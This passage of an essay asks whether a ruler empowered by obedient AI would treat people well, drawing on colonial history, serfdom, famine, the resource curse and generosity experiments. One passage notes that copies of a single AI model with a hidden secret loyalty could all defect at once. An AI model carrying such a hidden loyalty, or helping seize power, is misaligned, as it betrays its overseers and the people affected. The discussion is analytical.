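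cousin_it concludes from the contrast that abuse depends mostly on the difference in power. Herd replies that the horrors came from the rubber trade, which a ruler with superintelligent AI wouldn't need.

The timing of the abuses favours Herd. Leopold had the same legal powers in 1886 as in 1896, but the worst abuses came with the tyre boom. Geography gives Herd some support too. Lowes and Montero compared villages just inside the old company borders with villages just outside, where Leopold was equally sovereign but the companies had no monopoly. People inside the borders today have less schooling, less wealth and worse health. So the damage varied with rubber extraction while the ruler stayed the same.

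Neither comparison fully separates the effects of power and profit, however. The state's army grew during the same years as the rubber trade, and the companies had armed men in the villages inside the borders, so the real difference in power rose along with the profits. Roes also finds that the population crisis reached well beyond the rubber districts, partly because military columns lived by plundering the places they passed through.

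Profit can't be the whole explanation either. Rubber gave Leopold a motive, and his power meant that nothing stopped him from acting on it. Belgian coal was also profitable, and conditions in the mines were terrible, but nobody cut off miners' hands to increase output. Miners could strike, some Belgians could vote, and newspapers could report a massacre.

Racism may also have mattered. Bueno de Mesquita tries to rule it out by pointing to Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator who took power in 1965 and also looted the country and killed many of his subjects. Mobutu's example shows that misrule there didn't require racism, but not that racism made no difference under Leopold, whose victims were far more numerous. Leopold's system also wasn't unique to a colony with one owner and no parliament above him. Hochschild says that French, German and Portuguese colonies nearby copied its hostage-taking,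 with equally catastrophic results. If he is right, a parliament protects the people who elect it but does little for anyone else. Bueno de Mesquita, however, thinks governments at home restrained the other colonial powers at least modestly.

### Native Americans and the value of land

A ruler with machines wouldn't want forced labour, so cousin_it offers the early United States as a closer comparison. It had little use for Native Americans' work and drove them off their land.

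Native peoples around the Great Lakes were treated better while outsiders needed them. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes the region from the mid-seventeenth century on. French traders there depended on Native hunters for furs, and French governors depended on Native warriors against the British. Neither side could simply command the other, so they worked out shared customs for trading, marrying and settling murders. White dates the end of this arrangement to the years after the War of 1812, when the Americans no longer needed Native allies or feared them as allies of Britain.

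Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and the US Supreme Court sided with them against Georgia in 1832. But Georgians wanted the land for cotton and gold, and in 1838 soldiers still marched about 16,000 Cherokee west. By a common estimate, about 4,000 died in the camps and on the journey.

The historian Patrick Wolfe, in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), contrasts settlers' treatment of Native people with slavery. American slaveholders wanted more slaves because each one was worth money, so the law counted a child with any African ancestry as Black, whereas settlers wanted fewer Native people because each one had a claim to land. Enslaved people suffered terribly because they were useful, so it is hard to call their position better. But their owners had a reason to keep them alive, and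 settlers had no such reason to keep the Cherokee alive.

Herd can fairly answer that greed also caused the removal of the Cherokee, and that a ruler with a galaxy to spare wouldn't want their land in Georgia. But later history makes this answer less reassuring. The government moved the Cherokee to land that few settlers then wanted, and they were safe there only until settlers wanted it too. That happened within two generations, and under an act of 1887 and its successors Native peoples across the country lost about two-thirds of their remaining land. Still, a significant number of people did care about the Cherokee. The Removal Act passed the House of Representatives by only 102 votes to 97, after a large petition campaign by people with nothing to gain by opposing it.

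### Russian serfs

Russian landowners, by contrast, needed their peasants. Just before emancipation in 1861, private owners held more than 20 million serfs, who could not leave the estate and owed their lord labour or payments. Herd uses this example to argue that past suffering had practical causes. By this account, nobles were selfish but rarely sadistic, the worst abuses came from nobles facing ruin, and kinder treatment would have cost them money. Herd says that all of this comes from asking AI models, so it needs checking against historians' work.

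By 1859 Russian nobles had mortgaged about two-thirds of their serfs to state lenders, so many depended on what they could extract from their estates. The economist Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) traces serfdom itself to landowners' need for labour. Because Russia had plenty of land and few people, free peasants could have moved to whichever lord offered the best terms, so the lords got the state to forbid peasants to move. The lords' need for labour would have protected the peasants only if they had been able to leave.

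Herd understates the violence. In *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986), Steven Hoch studied the records of Petrovskoe, a large estate south-east of Moscow. The serfs there ate fairly well, as Olson's rancher comparison would suggest, but the bailiff had most of the adult men flogged at least once within about two years, largely for poor work and petty theft. Flogging was routine, though it was a means of management rather than sadism, which fits Herd's account of the motive.

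Nobody can be very confident that sadism was rare, because serfs had almost nobody to report it to. Darya Saltykova, a Moscow noblewoman, tortured serfs to death for years while officials dismissed complaints against her. Two of her serfs finally got a petition to Catherine the Great in 1762, and in 1768 a court found Saltykova guilty of 38 killings. In 1767, Catherine had made it a crime for serfs to petition the ruler against their owners.

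Some serf owners behaved like sensible stationary bandits. In *The Institutional Framework of Russian Serfdom* (2011), Tracy Dennison describes an estate of the very rich Sheremetev family whose officials registered serfs' property and enforced their contracts for a fee. Serfs there traded, lent money and even bought land. But most lords couldn't credibly promise to take only a fixed share. Olson's warlord gains from stopping at a third only if his farmers believe he will stop there next year too. In *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (2018), Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that emancipation raised farm productivity and that peasants ate better. They think a likely reason is that a serf who produced more had given his lord a reason to demand more.

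### Famine in India

cousin_it argues that spreading power to the people it affects usually helps them, and gives India as an example. Under British rule famines regularly killed millions, and after independence in 1947 they "instantly stopped".

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen studied the Bengal famine of 1943, which by his estimate killed about three million people. He calculated that Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice, and rural labourers, whose wages had not kept pace, could no longer afford it. In Calcutta, employers and the government supplied cheap food to workers the state needed in war industries, the docks and the railways, while landless families starved in the surrounding countryside.

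Sen later argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, because elections punish a government that allows one and a free press warns it in time. Such a government depends politically even on a landless labourer who may contribute almost nothing to the treasury, because the labourer's vote counts as much as a banker's.

Critics have disputed both parts of the argument. Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that Sen had relied on bad crop statistics and that Bengal really was short of rice. If so, the authorities still chose whom to feed, but they had less food to share out. Others question India's record since 1947. Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna estimated that about 130,000 more people than usual died during a drought in the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, despite democracy and a large relief programme. Dan Banik, in *Starvation and India's Democracy* (2007), documented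 deaths from hunger in poor districts that newspapers had reported on for years.

The decline of famine in India also matches the date of independence less closely than cousin_it suggests, so independence can't be the only cause. British officials drew up famine codes in the 1880s, and railways made it easier to move grain. After the first decade of the twentieth century, India had no famine on the old scale until 1943, during the Second World War. When the harvest failed in Bihar in 1966, huge shipments of American wheat helped prevent a disaster.

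Still, no famine in India since 1947 has come close to Bengal's. China under Mao, which had no opposition party or free press to raise the alarm, lost perhaps 30 million people to famine between 1959 and 1961. Voters seem to get protection from sudden, visible catastrophe, but much less from ordinary hunger. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that India's normal death rate exceeded China's by enough to account for more deaths every eight years than China's famine had caused.

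### What automation removes

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), applies this reasoning to AI. They base their argument on the *resource curse*, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor people and bad governments. A state that lives on oil doesn't need taxes from its citizens' work, so it lacks the reason 80,000 Hours described for looking after them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on every country and company that earns its money from machines. They recommend building AI that makes individual people more productive, so that others still need them.

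Equatorial Guinea fits the pattern. Oil companies found large reserves there in the 1990s, and income per head rose to the level of some European countries, but the government spent little on clinics and schools. In 2017 a French court convicted the president's son, who was also vice-president, of embezzlement and ordered the seizure of his Paris mansion. Broader evidence also supports the pattern, though less firmly. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross finds that oil wealth has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, finds that governments under threat of revolution tend to restrict public goods such as free assembly, which also help people organise a revolt, when their income needs little work from citizens. Governments that need citizens' work tend to expand these goods. But a 2011 study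 by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, which followed individual countries over very long periods, found no general tendency for oil to produce dictatorship. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remained one.

The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf are a harder case for Drago and Laine. Qatar could run its gas industry with very few of its own citizens, yet citizens pay no income tax and get free health care, free schooling and well-paid government jobs. Nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work. For years many of the labourers among them could not change jobs or leave the country without an employer's permission. The state needs the foreigners' work more than its citizens' work, yet the foreigners do much worse. Employers can replace any one labourer cheaply, so he has no more bargaining power than a serf had.

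Fear explains some of the generosity to citizens. In 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. But Qatar, which saw hardly any protest, also gave its civil servants large pay rises that year. Its rulers may care about their fellow Qataris, a small population many of whom they know or are related to. The example supports Herd, because it shows rulers sharing wealth with people whose labour they don't need. But these rulers also decide who counts as a citizen. Kuwait has been just as generous to its citizens, but since the emir suspended parliament in 2024, the government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and many of them have lost their benefits as a result.

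Even the richest oil state needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries. Davidson thinks obedient AI could end that dependence. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops seized Berlin, and the elected government fled. Kapp's troops held the capital, but civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Unable to govern without their cooperation, he gave up after four days.

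Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says that people who tried to seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this check. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts have required, and to refuse to help, as a soldier or an official might.

The possibility that soldiers will refuse orders has always been an unreliable check on rulers. Leopold's companies found plenty of people willing to serve them by paying agents commissions on rubber and bringing in sentries who had no ties to the villages. A Danish missionary whom Bueno de Mesquita quotes heard one soldier explain that his superiors killed soldiers who came back without rubber. Soldiers have been more likely to refuse when they faced people like themselves, so refusal has done more to protect a country's citizens from a coup than to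 protect a colony's people from its owners.

An AI system could in principle be more dependable than those soldiers, since nobody can bribe it with a commission or threaten its family. But copies of one model would tend to make the same decisions, so a single secret loyalty could make all of them defect at once, whereas Kapp would have had to win over thousands of clerks who could each decide for themselves.

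## Whether great wealth makes generosity cheap

A ruler served by obedient machines would have no selfish reason to feed anyone. Herd thinks the ruler could manage without one, because feeding everyone would cost almost nothing. The argument has two premises:

1. A person's own wants run out. A tenth palace adds less than the first, and Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy.
2. Most people care at least a little about others, and would rather see strangers live well than badly.

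Herd concludes that a ruler with nearly limitless resources would give enough to make everyone rich. The ruler would need to care about others only very slightly, since helping them would just mean telling an AI to improve their lives. Warren Buffett reasoned similarly when he pledged in 2010 to give away 99% of his fortune, writing that spending more than 1% of it on himself would not make him any happier.

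A ruler who captured all the Sun's energy could make everyone rich by giving away 1% of it. Divided among 8 billion people, that 1% would give each person more than 20 times as much power as all of humanity uses today.

But a ruler whose own wants have run out might still not hand over the 1%, because the ruler's concern for others may run out too.

### Dividing a fortune

Suppose a ruler divides wealth *W* between personal use *c* and gifts *g* to maximize satisfaction, *u*. At the best split, moving a dollar from one use to the other would not increase *u*. Three simple formulas for *u* lead to very different amounts of giving.

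Start with a ruler whose own wants and concern for others both fade in the same way:

*u* = ln *c* + *a* ln *g*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time its input doubles. It is a reasonable guess for personal wants, since Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found in *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013) that life satisfaction rises roughly in this way with income. The number *a* is the weight the ruler puts on giving. One more dollar of personal use adds 1/*c* to satisfaction, and one more dollar of gifts adds *a*/*g*. Setting these equal gives *g* = *ac*, so the share given away is

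*g*/*W* = *a*/(1 + *a*)

Wealth has dropped out, so this ruler gives the same share whether rich or poor.

Now suppose that only the ruler's own wants fade, while every dollar given is as satisfying as the one before:

*u* = ln *c* + *kg*

An extra dollar of personal spending is worth 1/*c*, and an extra dollar of gifts is always worth *k*. The ruler therefore spends on personal wants until *c* = 1/*k* and gives away the rest.

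The last ruler has personal wants that never fade and a concern for others that does:

*u* = *c* + *a* ln *g*

An extra dollar of personal use is always worth 1 to the ruler, and an extra dollar of gifts is worth *a*/*g*, where *g* is the amount already given. The ruler gives until these are equal, which happens at *a* dollars. The gift stays the same size as the ruler gets richer, so its share of the ruler's wealth falls towards zero.

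The table shows what each of 8 billion people would get from a ruler with $100 trillion, a little less than the world now produces in a year, and from a ruler with 10,000 times as much.

| What fades | Weight on giving | Each person's gift at $100 trillion | Each person's gift at 10,000 times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | *a* = 0.01 | $124 | $1.24 million |
| Only the ruler's own wants | 1/*k* = $1 trillion | $12,375 | about $125 million |
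| Only concern for others | *a* = $1 trillion | $125 | $125 |

Herd's claim fits the middle row best. Halving that ruler's concern would raise the amount kept from $1 trillion to $2 trillion, which hardly matters to someone with a million times as much. In the top row, a ruler who cares slightly about others gives away only a small share, but a small share of enough wealth still makes everyone rich. Herd's conclusion fails in the bottom row, even though that ruler also cares about other people.

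So the outcome depends on which want is satisfied first. The ruler in the bottom row need not want luxuries. Someone who wanted to settle every reachable star could always use more resources, and might feel that giving everyone on Earth a modest pension met any duty to them. That pension might still be enough to live on if machines made food and houses very cheap. But a ruler who wanted all the land and energy for a project would be bidding against everyone else for things that can't become cheap.

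### Whether concern grows with the number of people

The weight *a* depends on the ruler's character and also on how the ruler thinks about numbers of people. Suppose a ruler counts each stranger's well-being separately, at a millionth of the ruler's own. With 8 billion strangers, the weights add up to 8,000, and by the first formula the ruler gives away 99.99% of everything. A ruler with *a* = 0.01 values each stranger's well-being at only about a trillionth of the ruler's own.

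A millionth may be a higher bar than it sounds, because people don't usually add up their concern in this way. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If a ruler feels about humanity as these people felt about birds, the ruler will give hardly any more to a large population than to a small one. An AI adviser could point out the inconsistency, but the ruler might not mind it.

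### Spite and status

The formulas so far apply to a ruler who wishes other people well. If the ruler enjoys hurting them, great wealth makes cruelty cheap too. If *g* in the second formula stands for spending on harm, a spiteful ruler keeps a fixed sum for personal use and spends the rest on tormenting people. This is why Herd worries about sadists, despite thinking they are rare.

A taste for being richer than everyone else is much more common than sadism. Suppose the ruler in the top row also values the ratio of personal spending to gifts, with weight *r*:

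*u* = ln *c* + *a* ln *g* + *r*(ln *c* − ln *g*)

The share given away is now (*a* − *r*)/(1 + *a*). If *a* is 0.01 and *r* is 0.005, the gift falls by half. If *r* reaches 0.01, the ruler gives nothing, although the ruler's concern for others hasn't changed. The desire for rank directly offsets goodwill here, whereas Herd treats the desire for dominance as largely separate from goodwill. Goodwill slightly above zero is therefore not enough to produce a gift if the desire for rank is slightly greater.

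Herd can reply that a ruler could give everyone a mansion and still be billions of times richer, and that most people would rather be remembered as a great hero than as a great villain. If generosity wins admiration, a ruler who wants status will give more. That seems right for many people, but not for someone who enjoys owning what nobody else can have. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander suggests that land on Earth and objects from before superintelligence might remain prestige goods when almost everything else is plentiful. He considers this a fairly harmless kind of inequality, but it would do more harm if one person could claim the whole Earth, since everyone else lives there.

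### What people give when nobody can make them

Economists study unforced giving with the *dictator game*. One player receives some money and decides how much of it to pass to a stranger, who can't refuse or retaliate. A wholly selfish player would pass on nothing. Christoph Engel pooled well over 100 experiments in *Dictator games: a meta study* (2011) and found that players gave away about 28% of the money on average, while 36% of players gave nothing. *Aging and wisdom* (Lim and Yu, 2015) points out that almost 95% of these players were students. The few elderly players nearly always gave at least half.

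The dictator game may make people look more generous than they are, because players can only give. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List also let some players take a dollar from the other person. Only 35% of them gave anything, compared with 71% of players who could only give. Engel's analysis had found no significant effect of adding an option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed the data in 2014 and found a substantial one, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, a page that tracks attempts to check published results. Many players apparently give because giving nothing would look mean, and stop giving when they have the meaner option of taking money.

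Who starts with the money also matters. *Taking games*, another meta-analysis, compared ordinary dictator games with versions in which players take from the recipient. Recipients ended up with about 35.5% of the money in the taking versions and 27.5% in the giving ones. People seem more reluctant to take than to withhold. A ruler might therefore let people keep their homes and savings, but give much less to people who own nothing.

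Most of these experiments used small sums, so they can't show much about trillions. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 18 comparisons between dictator games with smaller and larger sums. Players gave a lower share of the larger sums, but only by 0.145 standard deviations, so the two groups' gifts would overlap almost completely. However, the larger sum was typically only $20. The drop grew as the gap between the sums widened, and the trend implies a drop of 0.44 standard deviations when one sum is 100 times the other. In the most extreme comparison, Bangladeshi players divided either one day's wages or 100 days' wages, and the share they gave fell by more than a standard deviation, though only 45 people took part.

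In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021), Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues had about 500 people pledge part of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. The share pledged fell as the prize rose from €5 to €100 to €1,000, but people still pledged about 20% of the €1,000 prize, which was roughly a month's salary for people their age. The number who pledged half hardly changed as the prize grew, but pledges of the entire prize, usually the most common choice in experiments like this, disappeared.

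As the sum rose, these people gave more money but a smaller share of the total. That puts them somewhere between the top and bottom rows of the table. Still, a month's salary doesn't cover everything a young person wants, so the experiment can't test Herd's argument, which is about what happens once a person's wants are met.

*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which two wealthy donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each, with almost no conditions. On average, the recipients spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 donated to charity. The researchers asked half of them to share their spending decisions on Twitter and the other half to keep theirs private, and the two groups were about equally generous. According to Big Think, the money raised a typical recipient's yearly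 income by about 10% in the rich countries and 125% in the poor ones, yet people in both spent similar amounts on others. One woman gave all of her money away in twenty $500 grants for projects such as a mural and a free food stand.

The result is encouraging, but two features of the study probably raised the figure. The recipients had answered an advertisement posted on social media by TED, which runs conferences about ideas for improving the world, so they may have been unusually public-spirited. They had also just received a large gift from strangers, which may have made them want to give too. And much of what they spent on others went to people they knew, whereas nearly all of a ruler's subjects would be strangers.

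### How much rich people give

If great wealth makes generosity cheap, rich people should give more easily. In *Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (2015), Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy ran dictator games with clients of a Dutch bank who had at least €1 million in their accounts. Each had €100 to divide with someone on a low income, and they gave away €71 on average, more than players in any earlier study. Other millionaires played a version in which the poorer person could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, and they gave €64. The millionaires were slightly more generous to people who had no power over them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people were kind only for their own benefit. But €100 means almost nothing to a millionaire, so the experiment shows that rich people will give away money they would hardly miss, but not how much they would give before they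 felt the loss.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, deliberately misdelivered envelopes to 360 households in a Dutch city. The households didn't know they were in a study. Half were rich, with average wealth of about €2.5 million, and half were poor, with about €27,000. Each envelope was thin enough to see through and held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either cash or a bank card that only the grandson could use. Rich households forwarded 81% of the envelopes, and poor households forwarded 38%.

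Greater need explains part of the gap. Poor households returned far fewer envelopes when there was cash inside, and fewer with each week that passed since payday, whereas rich households showed no such pattern. This supports Herd's view that pressure makes decent people behave worse. After the researchers allowed for these differences, rich households were still 31 percentage points more likely to return an envelope whose contents were useless to them, perhaps because they were better educated or less worn down by other worries. Returning an envelope takes about three minutes, so it tests consideration more than sacrifice.

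Other researchers have found the reverse. *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high* (2023) describes influential studies in which richer people donated less or behaved less ethically, and others in which they were more generous. The results may depend on the country, the kind of help and who is watching. Andreoni and colleagues note that two attempts to replicate one of the best-known findings unfavorable to the rich failed. It is hard to argue from this evidence that wealth reliably makes people either mean or kind.

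Billionaires come closer to a ruler's position, and as a group they give away a small share of their wealth. The Bridgespan Group, which advises charities and donors, estimated that American families worth at least $500 million gave 1.2% of their assets to charity in 2017, less than such fortunes normally earn in a year. The *Chronicle of Philanthropy* counted $16.2 billion in gifts from the 50 largest American donors in 2024. That equals about 0.3% of the $5.4 trillion that *Forbes* estimated the 400 richest Americans owned that year.

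Even people who promise to give away most of their money often grow richer. Signatories of the Giving Pledge promise to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, looked at the American billionaires who had signed in 2010. Thirty-two were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166% after inflation.

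Some rich people behave like the ruler in the middle row of the table. Chuck Feeney, who made a fortune from duty-free shops, gave away more than $8 billion and kept about $2 million. MacKenzie Scott had given away about $26 billion by the end of 2025, and still had tens of billions left because her Amazon shares kept rising in value. But a ruler who gave like an ordinary billionaire might be closer to the top row, giving about 1% a year. People would then depend on the ruler's fortune being vast, and on the gifts going to them rather than to a museum or a university.

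None of these givers had unlimited power, and a ruler who did might be more generous in some ways and less in others. Students needed their winnings for rent, which a ruler wouldn't. Billionaires often hold their wealth as shares that let them control a company, so giving it away means giving up power to rivals. They can also tell themselves that the government will look after the poor. But all of these givers lived among people whose respect they wanted, and none could decide whether the recipient ate that week. Some experimenters have varied a player's power over others directly, which is different from varying the money.

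### Homelessness in rich countries

cousin_it thinks history already shows how generous people are by nature, and that the answer is not very. If people were good enough, cousin_it argues, rich countries wouldn't have so much homelessness that they could easily prevent. On one night in January 2024, official counts found about 771,000 homeless people in the United States. The country can clearly afford to house them. Finland, which has a lower income per head, has cut homelessness by about four-fifths since the late 1980s, largely by building cheap flats and letting people move in before they have dealt with addiction or found work.

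Herd replies that this is still a world of scarcity. Herd agrees that leaders in such a world take most of what there is and leave scraps for everyone else, but argues that with superintelligence the scraps would become enormous. Herd also supports some form of wealth tax during the transition to that abundance.

Homelessness is partly a coordination problem, which a single ruler wouldn't face. Many Americans want the homeless to have homes but vote against new flats on their own street, and no one person can overrule them all. But cousin_it has a point about growth. The United States had less visible homelessness in the 1960s than in the 1980s, when it was much richer. Wealth made food and clothes cheaper, but in many cities it raised the price of housing, because people with more money were bidding for a limited number of homes.

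Growth hasn't made people give away a larger share of their income either. The annual survey *Giving USA* shows that Americans have given about 2% of national output to charity for roughly half a century, while average real income has more than doubled, as the first formula predicts. Foreign aid looks more like the third formula. By the OECD's figures, the governments of rich countries gave about 0.5% of national income in the early 1960s and 0.33% in 2024, and the United States and Britain have since made deep cuts. Aid was never purely generous, since governments also used it to win allies in the Cold War. But even if rich societies care about distant strangers, getting richer has not been enough to make them give a larger share.

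### Rivals who burn the surplus

cousin_it's next objection is that there may never be a surplus, because competition can use up any amount of wealth. A ruler who spends resources on ordinary people has fewer left for weapons and factories, and a rival who spends nothing on them may take over. The winners would then be the rulers who cared least. Herd expects any period of intense competition to be short, because rivals can't pour everything into weapons for ever without using them. Even during it, Herd thinks, 1% of a rapidly growing economy would provide more than people have ever had.

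Suppose two rulers start with equal resources, and a ruler who reinvests everything can double them each year. A generous ruler who gives up 1% of that growth grows by 99% a year instead, and after ten years has about 5% less than the selfish ruler. Ignoring the time it takes to travel between stars, the selfish ruler would need about 81 years to grow from humanity's present energy use to the whole output of a galaxy of 100 billion suns. By then the generous ruler would still have about two-thirds as much.

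Generosity at this level puts rulers at a disadvantage only slowly, so Herd is right that they could sustain it for a long time. But cousin_it's argument requires only a situation in which a small lead is decisive. If two rulers were so evenly matched that a 5% advantage would win a war, each would have a reason to cut the 1% spent on generosity, and machines would keep fighting whether or not anyone fed the people. A lone ruler would not face this pressure, but in one economic model a lone ruler also funds none of the good causes that a group would fund together.

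### Favourite creatures

cousin_it's most unusual objection is the one about a ruler who replaces people with newly designed favourites. It applies even if the ruler is rich, safe and generous, because the gifts might all go to the new creatures.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander describes a milder scenario in which billionaires settle the galaxy. There are about 400 billion stars and only about 3,000 billionaires, so they would need colonists. They might send poor people from Earth, but they might prefer their own descendants, or people genetically engineered to their specifications. After a few thousand years, nearly all of humanity would descend from these colonists. Alexander expects the founders to treat their descendants well, so most people alive then might have good lives. It would still be a poor result for people whose families had stayed on Earth,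 if they had hoped for a share of the galaxy.

A ruler might also favour new creatures on principle. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that people could eventually create digital minds that get far more happiness from each unit of resources than humans can. A ruler who wanted as much happiness as possible would then give everything to them. Existing people would get nothing, even though the ruler would pass every test of concern for others and the second premise of Herd's argument would be true.

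Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise that gives the digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. Anyone who cared mostly about the new minds would lose almost nothing by accepting it. If the resources were the Sun's energy, each human's share would still be about a quarter of the power all of humanity uses now. This is Herd's argument again, and it works well here because a ruler who put even a little separate value on existing people would have little reason to begrudge them such a small share. The argument wouldn't apply if the ruler valued people only for the happiness they produced, or came to find them ugly beside the new creatures and wanted them gone.

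## Experiments on whether power makes people more selfish

The formulas for dividing a fortune treat a ruler's concern for others as fixed, but holding power might change it. A ruler who at first gave away almost everything could later give away very little.

Psychologists have three main ideas about what power does to people:

- *Corruption.* Power makes people more selfish, whatever they were like before. If so, people who receive power at random should take more than people who don't, and honest people should get worse along with the rest.
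- *Release.* Power frees people to act on the character they already have. Selfish people should then become more selfish and kind people kinder, and the average might not move at all.
- *Responsibility.* Power makes people feel answerable for those who depend on them. It should then raise generosity, especially when the dependence is obvious.

Historical cases can't easily show whether power makes rulers cruel, because a cruel king may have been cruel before he took the throne. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing leaders at random. The leaders then start out much like everyone else, so if they behave worse on average, the position is probably the cause.

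### Early experiments

David Kipnis published the classic experiment, *Does Power Corrupt?*, in 1972. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), an undergraduate thesis, describes how 28 business students supervised workers from a distance on a simulated task. Half the supervisors could give raises, cut pay or transfer people, and the other half could only use persuasion. Supervisors with these powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 16% of those attempts.

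Supervisors who had powers over their workers rated them lower, and were more likely to think the workers did the job for the pay than because they wanted to. Only 35% of these supervisors said they would like to meet the worker for a coffee, compared with 79% of those who had to rely on persuasion. Perhaps a worker whose effort you have bought seems less admirable than one who agreed to help. The supervisors had nothing to gain from these attitudes, so this isn't selfishness, but contempt and distance could weaken intrinsic concern. A ruler whom everybody obeys would also find it hard to tell who would have helped willingly.

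MacLellan asked several experts whether anyone had published a replication of Kipnis's experiment, and none knew of one. In MacLellan's own small rerun, supervisors rarely used their powers. The rerun covered only 28 attempts at influence, too few to overturn Kipnis's result, but it suggests that the result may depend on what students think good managers do.

The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is more famous but much weaker evidence. Students playing guards in a mock prison mistreated students playing prisoners until Philip Zimbardo, who ran the experiment, stopped it after six days. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier used the experiment's archives to show that the organisers had coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners.

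In 2003 Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the approach-inhibition theory, which has guided most research since. They argued that powerful people encounter more rewards and fewer threats, so they focus on what they might gain, feel better, think less carefully and hold back less. They also argued that people without power watch for danger and restrain themselves.

The theory predicts that powerful people will act on their impulses, but not whether those impulses will be kind. In *From Power to Action* (2003), Adam Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Joe Magee found that people who had just written about a time when they had power were more likely to do something about an annoying fan blowing on them. They were also more likely to act in a game about shared resources, whether that meant giving to the group or taking from it. Sturm and Antonakis similarly suggest in their review,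 *Interpersonal Power* (2015), that whether power does good or harm may depend on the individual, because it gives people the freedom to express themselves.

### Leaders with real money

Most of these studies asked people to imagine or remember having power, but Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave participants actual power in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In their first experiment, they randomly chose 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school as leaders. Each leader decided how much money to pay themselves and one or three anonymous followers, who sat in the same room and had no say.

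By default, a leader received about $12.30 and each follower about $10.60. One alternative paid everyone the same, at a small cost to the leader. A selfish option gave the leader $2.80 more and took $3.36 from the followers in total. Some leaders also had a very selfish option, which gave them an extra $8.40 and took from the followers in the same proportion. The instructions described the options only by their payoffs and didn't mention power.

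Bendahan and colleagues explain what they expected with a simple model. Let *x* be how much the leader takes and *n* the most that others would consider acceptable. Leaving aside the money the leader starts with, the leader's satisfaction is

*u* = *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *l* is the leader's gain from each unit taken. The last term is the amount taken beyond the norm, multiplied by *c*(*p*), the guilt or discomfort that each of those units causes. By assumption, *c* falls as power *p* rises. Suppose *l* is 5. A leader whose discomfort is 7 stops at the norm, because each further unit would bring a net loss of 2. If more power reduces the discomfort to 4, each further unit brings a net gain of 1, and the leader takes as much as the rules allow. So a modest drop in discomfort can move a leader from stopping at the norm to taking the maximum.

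In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues ran the same game with students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows how often leaders chose a selfish or very selfish option. The left-hand figures are the rates predicted by the researchers' statistical model, and the right-hand figures are the share of leaders in each group who chose such an option.

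| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

In both experiments, leaders with more options were more selfish. Having more followers made a large difference in the Swiss experiment but none in Giurge and colleagues' experiment. The students in the latter had to answer questions about moral dilemmas before they chose, which may have made them more careful. Giurge and colleagues' result for options also lost statistical significance when they added back 14 excluded leaders, whose sessions were so small that anonymity was doubtful.

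It is also unclear whether these changes should be called "power". The fourth option brought the leader three times the extra money, and people are more likely to do wrong for a bigger reward. It may also have made the ordinary selfish option look moderate by comparison. List's players gave less once they could also take money, probably for a similar reason. Adding followers spread the harm more thinly, as Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge. A leader with three followers could gain an extra $8.40 by costing each of them $3.36, while a leader with one follower gained $2.80 by costing that person the same amount. Leaders might find the first choice more acceptable even if their conscience had not changed.

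Real rulers do face choices like this, since taking a dollar from each of 8 billion people would bring in $8 billion at little loss to each person. But money never loses its appeal in the model, whereas a ruler who already owned more than anyone could use might have an *l* close to zero. Even slight discomfort would then keep that ruler from taking more, unless the ruler wanted something other than money.

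### Whether honest leaders do better

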